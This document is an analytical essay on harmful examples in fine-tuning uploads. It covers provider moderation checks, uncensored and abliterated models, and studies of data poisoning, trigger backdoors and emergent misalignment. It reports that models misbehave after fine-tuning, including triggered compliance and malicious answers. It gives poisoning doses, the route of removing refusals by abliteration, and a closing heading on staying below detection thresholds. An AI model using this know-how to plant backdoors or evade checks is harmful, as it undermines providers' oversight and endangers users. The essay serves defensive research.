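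Customers quote OpenAI's rejection message in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on the company's forum. The message says the file contains "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or tries to create outputs that do. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some, and one customer in the thread had trained on examples that OpenAI's public moderation classifier flagged. But the message doesn't state the limit, or whether it is a number of examples or a share of the file. An accepted file may therefore still contain harmful examples, and OpenAI could reject a file in which well under 10% of the examples are harmful.

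The rules of the model check are a little clearer. OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its test replies fail in any one category. It tells the customer which category, but doesn't publish the thresholds. In one job, logged by a customer in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI validated the files within seven seconds, trained the model for about 47 minutes, and then began testing it against the usage policies.

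Some of the secrecy is deliberate. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 complained about rejected images, and an OpenAI employee replied that the company had at first kept its error messages vague "to prevent abuse". A precise message would help honest customers fix their files but also help attackers.

Microsoft sets the thresholds for both checks, and customers can't change them, even if they have permission to loosen the content filters on a finished model. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organization with that permission whose fine-tuning job still failed because of "violence (70)". The error message had a place for the line numbers of sample violations, so Microsoft's system evidently counts and locates the lines it flags.

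But Microsoft says it doesn't store training data in connection with these evaluations and keeps only the final verdict on whether the model is deployable. If so, it could count the models it had blocked, but not the harmful examples in the files used to train them.

Google's documentation covers training files in less detail. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends starting with 100 examples and explains the format, but doesn't mention a check for harmful content. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google does use automated classifiers to detect abuse of its models, and may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days for employees to review. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Even if Google published a rate of abusive prompts, the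 rate would therefore leave out many of its larger customers, and it would cover prompts rather than training data.

Amazon promises not to look at customers' data on Bedrock, its main AI service, with exceptions for certain models and for images of child sexual abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* calls this policy "zero operator access", and the automated detection it describes covers a model's inputs and outputs, not training files. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) explains that Bedrock trains a separate copy of the model that only the customer can use.

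The company that made the model may know even less about these files. Anthropic says in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that customers' training data stays within their own AWS environment. It also says that its fine-tuning technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful outputs, but it gives no test results to support this.

Thinking Machines Lab leaves most of the responsibility to the customer. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor what customers upload, and describe no routine check of files or models. The company may also let customers download the weights of open models they have tuned, after which it can't see how anyone uses them.

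Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines may well run checks that they don't describe. Providers have some reason not to disclose their defences, and they didn't write these pages as complete descriptions.

### Why the figures are missing

Privacy is an obstacle to auditing these files. They often contain a company's customer conversations, medical notes or internal documents, and few businesses would upload them if the provider's staff could browse them. Thinking Machines Lab promises to use customers' content only to provide the service and comply with the law. Microsoft lets customers of one of its services delete a fine-tuned model at any time. A researcher auditing last year's jobs might find that both the files and the models no longer existed.

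These rules make it hard to study old files, but a provider can still count the examples its classifier flags before deleting each file. Reporting that 2% of examples were flagged last quarter, for example, would reveal nothing about any one customer. Commercial caution probably explains the lack of published rates as much as privacy does, since a high rate would look bad and a low one might raise doubts about the checks.

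### Files that customers say were wrongly rejected

The most common complaint is that OpenAI rejected a file after its own public classifier had found nothing wrong. *Fine-tuning blocked* describes a file that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model, although the classifier had flagged nothing even at a very strict setting. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes much the same experience and asks whether there was a hidden threshold for the file as a whole. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports that Microsoft also rejected a file, in this case for violence, after OpenAI's classifier had passed it.

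One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* reported that the public classifier had flagged 17 of their 900 examples, and that OpenAI still rejected the file after they removed all 17. The original flag rate was 1.9%, which is within the range for public datasets. Published flag rates for real uploads are rare, but one file from one annoyed customer can't tell us much.

The public classifier and the file check evidently differ, but it isn't clear how. The file check may cover more categories. OpenAI doesn't list the file check's categories, but it does list the 13 in its model check, and the public classifier has no equivalent for four of those: advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. If the file check covers similar categories, a file could pass the public classifier and still break the rules.

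The public classifier also misses some harmful content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports its accuracy by category as the area under the precision–recall curve. This measure combines how many harmful items a classifier finds with how often its flags are right, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.747 for advice on illegal acts and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Scores also depend on how common each category is in the test data, so small differences mean little. But the classifier seems much less reliable at detecting instructions for crime or self-harm than at detecting sexual content, so some customers who thought their files were clean may have been wrong.

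Other complaints come from people working on sensitive subjects. An academic who wanted GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse couldn't get the data accepted, then tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of political tweets, which OpenAI also rejected. Another customer had the same trouble with election campaign emails. In *Mental health training data warning*, a research student says 800 examples based on people's accounts of their mental health failed the check. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a developer says they couldn't train a personal therapy assistant and found no way to challenge the decision.

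Several of these files probably had a harmful share of zero, because the offending text was in the prompts. The student's answers only named a likely cause of the distress, and the academic's labeled what other people had written. Ayala's organization also needed its violent examples for a classifier.

Providers can have good reasons to train on abusive material. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku to moderate internet forum comments, including insults, threats and explicit content, and its accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) separates rules for users from rules for model behaviour, and a well-labelled file of abusive comments needn't break either.

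### Checks that change their verdict

Some customers got different results from the same data. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer reports that OpenAI had begun rejecting data it had previously accepted. The customer also ran two jobs at once with the same examples, formatted slightly differently. One finished, and OpenAI blocked the other.

The model check can be inconsistent too. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job on GPT-4.1 mini with the same data, seed and settings. The first model had passed the check, but the second failed. The data was unlikely to be dangerous, since it paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. The fault was probably in the check, because a reply in the thread said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

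Microsoft's image checks may also have changed. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) asked whether the threshold for detecting CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) had changed that month. A Microsoft support moderator thought OpenAI had probably made the rule stricter. If providers adjust their checks like this, rejections could rise even if what customers upload stays the same.

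A failed model check is harder to dismiss as a false positive than a failed file check, because even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 was angry that OpenAI had failed a $500 job for harassment when the training data was for a specialized programming language. The model might really have become more likely to produce harassment. But narrow technical data seldom weakens refusals, so it is at least as likely that the automated judge misclassified a strange reply, as Llama Guard did with single-letter answers.

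### Why complaints can't give a rate

Some of the complaints are mistaken. The customer wguo6358 estimated that OpenAI had wrongly flagged almost 80% of a set of industrial images, but later realized that the pictures contained human faces, which OpenAI's rules for image fine-tuning don't allow. Another customer in the same thread put the rate of false flags at about 100 in 22,000, or 0.5%. Neither figure is a measured false positive rate, and the first mostly counts images that were flagged correctly.

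Many rejections also have nothing to do with harmful content. Hassan K (2025), a Microsoft customer, uploaded engineering documents and pictures of equipment. The job failed because the system had skipped more than 200 examples, the most it allows:

| Reason for skipping an image | Number |
|---|---|
| Not an image | 889 |
| Too large | 35 |
| Contains a CAPTCHA | 131 |
| Contains faces | 6 |
| Contains people | 1 |

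Only 138 of the 1,062 skipped examples (13%) broke a rule about content, and most of those were supposed CAPTCHAs. Without the technical problems, the file would have been under the limit, so counting it as a rejected harmful file would be a mistake. Similarly, the job in OpenAI's log failed after repeated internal errors in the safety test, not because the model did badly.

Even if every complaint were accurate, we wouldn't know how many customers had the same problem and said nothing. The number of complaints is

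complaints = jobs × rejection rate × share of rejected customers who complain

Suppose that customers submitted 200,000 jobs and posted 20 complaints about rejections. If one rejection in 100 leads to a complaint, the provider rejected 2,000 jobs, or 1%. If one in 1,000 does, it rejected 20,000, or 10%. The number of complaints doesn't show which rate is right.

The people who complain on forums about rejected files are also unrepresentative. Someone whose file was harmful has little reason to post about it, and someone whose harmful file got through may never find out. Forum posts therefore mostly describe apparent false positives and almost never the checks' successes or misses. They are reasonable evidence that false positives happen, particularly with political and medical data, but they don't establish whether most rejected files are harmless.

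### What people do when nobody checks

Public model hubs give a better idea of what people want. People who remove a model's refusals and upload the result to Hugging Face usually say so. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched the site for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By September 9, 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with about 43.1 million recorded downloads.

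The label is usually accurate. The study gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. GPT-5 judged the replies, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with a human 99.7% of the time about whether a reply complied.

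These counts may be too high, because the search words included "roleplay", which many people use for ordinary fiction, and the study kept doubtful cases. But the counts also leave out any model whose maker didn't use one of the search words. One account owned 1,593 of the repositories, and many of the most active accounts specialize in converting existing models to other formats. The number of people who set out to remove safeguards is therefore probably much smaller than 8,608.

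Downloads are also concentrated, with five accounts having 60.6% of the total. One person can download the same model many times. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The modified repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time.

The 0.4% figure does not measure the proportion of fine-tuning customers who are malicious, because people on Hugging Face choose what to publish. Honest companies seldom publish models they fine-tune for tasks such as sorting invoices, and attackers don't need to publish theirs. Some people also want an uncensored model for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction or studying cybercrime.

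The number of such models has grown since then. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, counts more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal numbers that is associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. The report cites a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which says abliteration is now the most common way to remove safeguards on the site. The 6,000 can't be compared directly with the 8,608, because the 8,608 included models modified in any way.

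Abliteration doesn't require a fine-tuning file full of harmful answers, and a growing number of people are using it to remove refusals without assembling the kind of dataset that defence papers simulate. The hubs are good evidence of demand for models without safeguards, but they offer almost no information about p, the harmful share of an attacker's upload.

### Whether free models draw attackers away

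Attackers can avoid the file check by training an open-weight model themselves, though they no longer need to. They can download one that somebody else has already modified, or remove the refusals through abliteration, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Neither requires an account with a company that might ban them, and nobody monitors the prompts afterwards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that even before abliteration became popular, researchers had stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

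The main reason to attack a closed model rather than an open one is that it may be more capable. But the best closed models are generally not the ones customers can fine-tune. The newest version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning dates from April 2025. NPR cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If so, the best open models of late 2026 should be at least as capable as that version of GPT-4.1, and an attacker would gain little by tampering with it. An attacker would have more reason to target Gemini, or GPT-5 if they are among the few customers who can tune it.

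Services that tune open models attract a different sort of misuse. An attacker could use Thinking Machines just for its computing power and then download the weights. Safeguards on the hosted model would not matter after that, but the company could inspect the uploaded file during training.

Free models should therefore reduce the number of attacks on closed services, but the attackers who remain may be more capable and determined than average. They want something a free model can't give them, and they know the provider will check their files. This is consistent with harmful data being a very small share of all uploads but carefully disguised in the few uploads that matter most. Nobody outside the providers can confirm this, because people who moved to free models never appear in any provider's records.

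### What providers could publish

Providers could settle much of this without releasing any customer's examples. Partial precedents already exist. Amazon reserves the right to share anonymized classifier metrics but stores neither users' inputs nor the model's outputs (AWS, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*). Google's system produces statistics about the training data for each job, though only the customer sees them (Google Cloud, *REST Resource*). OpenAI publishes service reliability figures aggregated across customers and models (OpenAI, *Elevated Error Rates in Fine Tuning on gpt-4o-mini*, 2025).

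The most useful figures would be these:

| Figure | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Number of files by size and flag rate | Whether 10% is typical, rare or almost unknown |
| Share of flagged and unflagged examples that reviewers judge harmful | How far flag rates differ from true harmful shares |
| Files rejected, by category and by technical fault | How many rejections concern harmful content |
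| Models that fail the model check after a file with no flags | How often apparently harmless data weakens refusals |
| Rejections reversed after human review | How many honest customers the checks block |
| Accounts banned for malicious fine-tuning | How many deliberate attacks the provider catches |

Providers should publish the share of flagged examples per file as a distribution, because an average would hide the differences between files. Broad bands would be enough, such as no flags, under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and over 10%, and would avoid giving attackers the exact threshold for rejection.

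To turn flag rates into harmful shares, reviewers would have to label a sample. If f is the flag rate, a the share of flagged examples that are truly harmful, and b the share of unflagged examples that are, then

p = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Suppose that the classifier flags 2% of examples. Reviewers check 400 of the flagged examples and find that 30% are harmful. They also check 5,000 unflagged examples and find that 10 are harmful, or 0.2%. The harmful share of all examples is then about 0.8%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 0.6% to 1.1%, which is precise enough to rule out 10%. The sample should come from many customers, since one bad file could otherwise distort the result.

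This is the hardest part to reconcile with privacy, because somebody has to read the examples. A provider could ask customers to volunteer their files, perhaps in exchange for a discount, but attackers and hospitals wouldn't volunteer. It could also have a small internal team label examples during the file check and keep only the totals, if its contracts allowed this.

The other figures are counts, and a provider can protect those by leaving out any group with only a few customers. It can also add a little random noise. If each customer appears in only one band, adding or removing a customer changes one count by one. At a common setting, differential privacy, a standard method for hiding such changes, would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would make no practical difference to a count of 500 files.

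Before its fine-tuning service closes, OpenAI could publish such counts for the service's whole life, if it has kept the records. The count of banned accounts would be the most direct evidence of deliberate attacks, but would include only the attackers OpenAI had caught.

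## Whether damage follows the share or the number of harmful examples

The standard research file has 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. A company that uploads 50,000 ordinary conversations with a harmful share of 0.5% trains its model on 250 harmful examples. Its harmful share is a twentieth of the research file's, but it has two and a half times as many harmful examples. The company has little to worry about if damage depends on the share, but if damage depends on the count, its file is worse than the research file and the argument over whether 10% is realistic is irrelevant.

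Whether the share or the number of harmful examples matters more depends on the kind of damage. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, depend mostly on the number. A general loss of refusals probably depends on both, but few experiments have tested this properly.

### Fifty harmful examples in three files

Suppose a provider trains the same model on three files, each with 50 harmful examples. The last two columns of the table show how many harmful examples in a 5,000-row file would do the same damage, depending on whether damage follows the share or the number of harmful examples.

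| File size (n) | Harmful share (p) | Equivalent if only the count matters | Equivalent if only the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 5 |

The truth could also lie in between. A simple way to express this is to suppose that damage depends on

h / nᵃ

Damage depends only on the count of harmful examples if a = 0, and only on their share if a = 1. If a = 0.5, the 50 harmful examples in the largest file do as much damage as about 16 would in the 5,000-row file. If a were negative, adding clean data would make the damage worse.

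There are reasons to expect either rule. In one pass over the file, the total push against the model's refusals is roughly

push ≈ (η / B) × [h × g_H + (n − h) × g_C]

where η is the step size, B the number of examples in each batch, g_H the average push from a harmful example and g_C the average push from a clean one. If clean examples hardly affect refusals, g_C is close to zero and the push depends on h alone. Yi and colleagues' gradient measurements for clean files fit this case. If many of the clean examples are refusals, g_C is negative and enough of them can cancel the harm. If they are general instructions like Alpaca's, g_C is positive, and a larger file does more damage even when h stays the same.

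The share matters more if training continues until the loss stops falling. The model has then minimized its average loss over the file, (1 − p) × L_clean + p × L_harmful, which depends on the number of examples n and the number of harmful ones h only through the share p. But even the share matters little if the model can learn when to give each kind of answer.

The number of training passes complicates the comparison, because neither h nor p counts repeats. A researcher who gives every file the same number of training steps, to keep compute equal, can get a misleading result. If the steps cover 5,000 examples, the model would go through the 500-row file ten times and train on harmful answers 500 times. It would go through only a tenth of the 50,000-row file and train on about five. The largest file would look safest even if only the number of harmful examples in the file mattered.

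### Why the usual tests can't separate them

Most defence papers keep n at 1,000 and vary p. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) is typical. It fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples, and reports these harmful scores without a defence:

| Harmful share | Harmful count | Clean examples | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 16.2% |
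| 30% | 300 | 700 | 57.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 71.3% |

The damage clearly grows with the amount of harmful data, but the share and number of harmful examples rise together in every row, so the results are equally consistent with damage following either one. The number of clean examples also falls, which could separately affect the damage. *GradShield* has the same limitation.

Changing the file size at a fixed share doesn't show whether damage follows the share or the number of harmful examples, because that number rises with the file size. To separate the two, a researcher has to hold the number of harmful examples constant and add clean data.

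### Openly harmful data

The best-known evidence that a small number of harmful examples is enough to cause damage comes from a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models for five passes on files of only harmful examples. The table shows the share of 330 harmful instructions that each model fully complied with.

| Model | Before | 10 harmful examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
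| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals and cost less than $0.20. Llama's ten-example run took only five training steps. In the 100-example runs, the number of passes through the data made little difference.

The harmful share was 100% in all of these files, so it can't explain why Llama became more harmful with 50 examples than with 10. But the results don't show whether 10 harmful examples would do the same damage if mixed with 5,000 clean ones.

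Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested much lower shares. They built 5,000-example files with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 harmful examples (0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%). The clean examples were book passages, split so that the model had to continue the text. They trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five passes over the data with a form of LoRA. They sent each model 50 harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how specific, convincing and willing they were.

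Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same files. After five passes, a model with ten times as many parameters scored roughly 0.15 higher, on average, and most of this difference had appeared by the second pass. The trend also held for a second set of files, where the added examples were politically biased answers. This case is closer to accidental contamination, since a company might collect one-sided articles without noticing. The trend was similar for a third set, designed to teach a backdoor in code, but could have been due to chance.

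Google's Gemma 2 was the exception, as its larger versions seemed to learn less harmful behavior than its smaller ones. After five passes through the training data, Bowen and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that this trend was real. They couldn't tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the smallest one was unusually vulnerable.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. OpenAI's model check blocked the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on the harmful answers, which suggests that they had learned it too.

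These results matter because they cover the range below 5% that most defence papers skip. They show that 25 to 100 harmful examples among thousands of clean ones can do real damage, so a low share doesn't guarantee safety. But because every file had 5,000 examples, the results don't separate the effect of share from the effect of count. The score also compares each model with its state before fine-tuning, so some of the measured damage may come from the harmless book passages. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that even their rates might be well above real ones. They note that if someone plants harmful text on the web for developers to collect, the real rate could be orders of magnitude below 0.5%.

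### A near-constant number for backdoors

The most direct test is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They held the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data, first in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and then in fine-tuning.

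For pretraining, the team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and repeated every run with three random seeds, which made 72 models in all.

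The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with an increase of more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the effect was about the same even though the share was more than 20 times smaller.

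A second pretraining experiment used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success rate was similar across very different shares once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. The team suspects that the number of training steps with poisoned data also matters.

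The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a customer's upload would do. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on files containing three kinds of example:

- ordinary instructions with helpful answers
- harmful requests with refusals
- harmful requests that included a trigger, with harmful answers

The second and third kinds were always equal in number. Each run made one pass through its training data, which included 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Whether the model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

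They summarized the Llama results with a fitted formula, in which h is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^h)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n = 1,000 and about 34 when n = 100,000. In h / nᵃ, this corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.02, so success depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, the formula predicts a success rate of about 86% whether the file has 5,000 or 50,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula, so the weak dependence on n is more reliable than the exact numbers.

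GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Teaching it to switch languages with a success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the file had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At the largest size, that is less than 0.1% of the file.

The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant when only the file size changes, but it varies with other settings. In GPT-3.5 files of 1,000 examples, it ranged from 20 to 90, with lower learning rates requiring more. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

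Later studies of hidden behaviour have given mixed results. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples made models reveal similar amounts of their training data whether the file had 2,500 examples or 10,000. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which planted a hidden liking for a particular subject, found that the effect followed the share rather than the number. Its models were affected about as much by 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as by 4,000 out of 10,000.

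The number needed may also be higher for more complicated behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examined backdoors in models that act as agents and found that the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when poisoned documents made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data. Both shares are higher than the 0.00016% that was enough for gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model. But each of these results comes from a single run, and reducing the share also reduced the number of poisoned documents.

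Dilution can even strengthen a triggered behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) kept 5,000 poisoned examples fixed and added clean ones. The behaviour was absent when the model trained on the poisoned examples alone, but appeared in 72% of triggered replies when poisoned examples made up about 5% of the file. When the file size was fixed instead, the effect was strongest with 30% of the examples poisoned and disappeared at 0% and 100%. The researchers think clean examples help the model learn to link the behaviour to the trigger. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In cases like this, *a* is negative, and a file with a lower share of poisoned examples can be more dangerous than one with a higher share.

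### Why refusals may behave differently

A model can easily learn a backdoor alongside clean data because it can fit both, refusing harmful requests without the trigger and complying with those that include it. Adding more clean data doesn't train away the triggered behaviour, so the number of harmful examples needed to create the backdoor hardly changes.

Accidental harmful data has no such trigger. A dangerous answer in a company's chat log follows an ordinary request, and the same log may contain refusals of very similar requests. The model can't fit both kinds of example, so what it learns should depend partly on how many there are of each.

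Souly and colleagues' results show that one kind of damage can occur without the other. They trained one Llama model on a file of 1,000 examples that included 100 harmful answers, the standard research dose. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger but refused all of those without it. The file also contained 100 refusals, which helped teach the model the difference. If the harmful count alone determined the damage, this model would have lost its ordinary refusals too.

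Qi and colleagues tested what refusals do when there is no trigger. They kept 100 harmful examples fixed and added safety examples to GPT-3.5's training file:

| Safety examples added | Harmful share | Requests fully complied with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 67% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 23.0% |

The number of harmful examples stayed the same and the damage fell by three quarters, so damage to the model's general refusals doesn't depend on the count alone. But the share alone doesn't explain the result either. Halving the share by adding film reviews would probably help much less, because they don't teach a model to refuse anything. When Qi and colleagues put a trigger in the 100 harmful requests and again added 100 refusals, the model complied with 63.3% of requests that included the trigger and 4.2% of those that didn't.

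*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing dilution with ordinary data. It uses examples that weaken refusals but that a content audit doesn't flag, so its files strictly have h = 0. Adding dialogue summaries or school mathematics to 1,000 of these examples only partly reversed the damage. In a separate test with file size fixed at 1,000, low shares of these examples produced small or unstable changes. This suggests that a is between 0 and 1, at least for this unusual kind of data.

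Harmful examples included by accident can also cause damage even when they make up a small share of the data, as Zong and colleagues found when they removed the few unsafe examples from LLaVA's training data.

### Where bad advice and insecure code begin to spread

Harmful data included by accident is more likely to be subtly wrong, like insecure code or poor medical advice, than openly criminal. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could make it behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

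In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the point at which the damage begins. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on files of 6,000 examples that mixed good answers with bad ones. They asked the model 44 questions on other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and counted the answers that were malicious or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

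Mild misbehaviour appeared once subtly wrong health advice made up 25% of the file, or 1,500 examples. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75%, or 4,500 examples. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for a customer to notice.

The model's internal activity changed well before the model misbehaved. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features people can interpret, revealed a feature linked to toxic characters. That feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the file, or 300 examples, was bad, although the model still gave no malicious answers to the test questions.

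Newer experiments show that those questions can miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary format | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary format | GPT-4.1, code format |
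|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the code format, some misbehaviour was already present when 5% of the file was insecure code. GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour hardly changed between 20% and 90%, so most of the damage had occurred by 20%. For some questions, the rate fell as the share of insecure code rose.

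Dubiński and colleagues also mixed safe recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip and to none from someone bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1 was less predictable and gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

These models had in effect learned an unplanned backdoor, triggered by code or fish. This may explain why dilution gives such different results, since clean conversations teach the model how to behave in general but don't contradict what it learned about code. At a 10% share of insecure code, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the ordinary format, although earlier experiments had found misbehaviour after training on a similar amount of insecure code without clean data. The clean data therefore diluted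 the damage in ordinary answers, but some misbehaviour remained when the trigger was present.

Training on clean data afterwards has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the visible misbehaviour from a model trained on 6,000 insecure examples by training it on 120 secure ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, and still found misaligned answers in the code format. The rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate in the ordinary format.

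Low rates of misalignment need to be compared with a baseline, because even harmless data can produce them. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, models trained on two sets of odd but harmless preferences gave answers that counted as misaligned 5.9% and 4.5% of the time. Another group reported a similar rate, 4.0%, after training on insecure code. A 5% rate is therefore weak evidence that bad examples caused the misalignment, unless a comparable model trained on good examples scores much lower. The 20% to 40% rates in the code format are much stronger evidence.

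Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces emergent misalignment back to individual training examples and finds that dividing them into good and bad is too crude. Two files with 300 pieces of bad advice each could therefore have quite different effects.

The 25% threshold for health advice is probably the most relevant to an honest customer, because accidental errors would usually be mixed with correct answers on the same subject. Few companies would upload a file in which a quarter of the advice was dangerous. But errors may be concentrated in one topic or product, as the poison was in the fish recipes, and the model could then behave badly on that topic even if the overall share were much lower.

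### An experiment that would separate them

The number of harmful examples predicts backdoors better than their share does, with Draganov and colleagues' hidden preferences as the main exception. Emergent misalignment on ordinary questions depends more on the share, though this doesn't hold in situations that resemble the harmful data. To predict whether a model will still refuse harmful requests in general, one also needs to know what the rest of the file trains it to do. The company with 250 harmful conversations among 50,000 could be at more risk than the 0.5% suggests, particularly if its other conversations contain few refusals.

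A better test would vary the share and the number of harmful examples separately, by putting 0, 5, 15, 50 or 150 openly harmful examples with no trigger into files of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Researchers would need to repeat this with different kinds of clean data, such as a narrow task, general instructions, and general instructions that include some refusals. With those three kinds of data and three seeds for each combination, the test would take 135 runs, about as many as Cao and colleagues did for their study of harmless data.

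Every run should use the same learning rate and make one pass, so that the model sees each harmful example once. A smaller set of runs with five passes would show whether repeating 10 harmful examples five times does as much damage as training once on 50 different ones. The files with no harmful examples are essential, because larger clean files can weaken refusals by themselves. Researchers should subtract that effect before they compare the files that contain harmful examples.

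They could then find how many harmful examples it takes to raise harmful compliance by, say, 20 points at each file size. If it takes h₁ examples in a file of size n₁ and h₂ in a file of size n₂, then

a = log(h₂ / h₁) / log(n₂ / n₁)

If 15 harmful examples are enough to damage a model in a file of 5,000 and it takes 150 in a file of 50,000, then a is 1 and providers should worry about the share. If 15 are enough in both files, a is 0, and a file of 50,000 would be dangerous at a harmful share of 0.03%.

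## What a deliberate attacker could keep below a detection threshold

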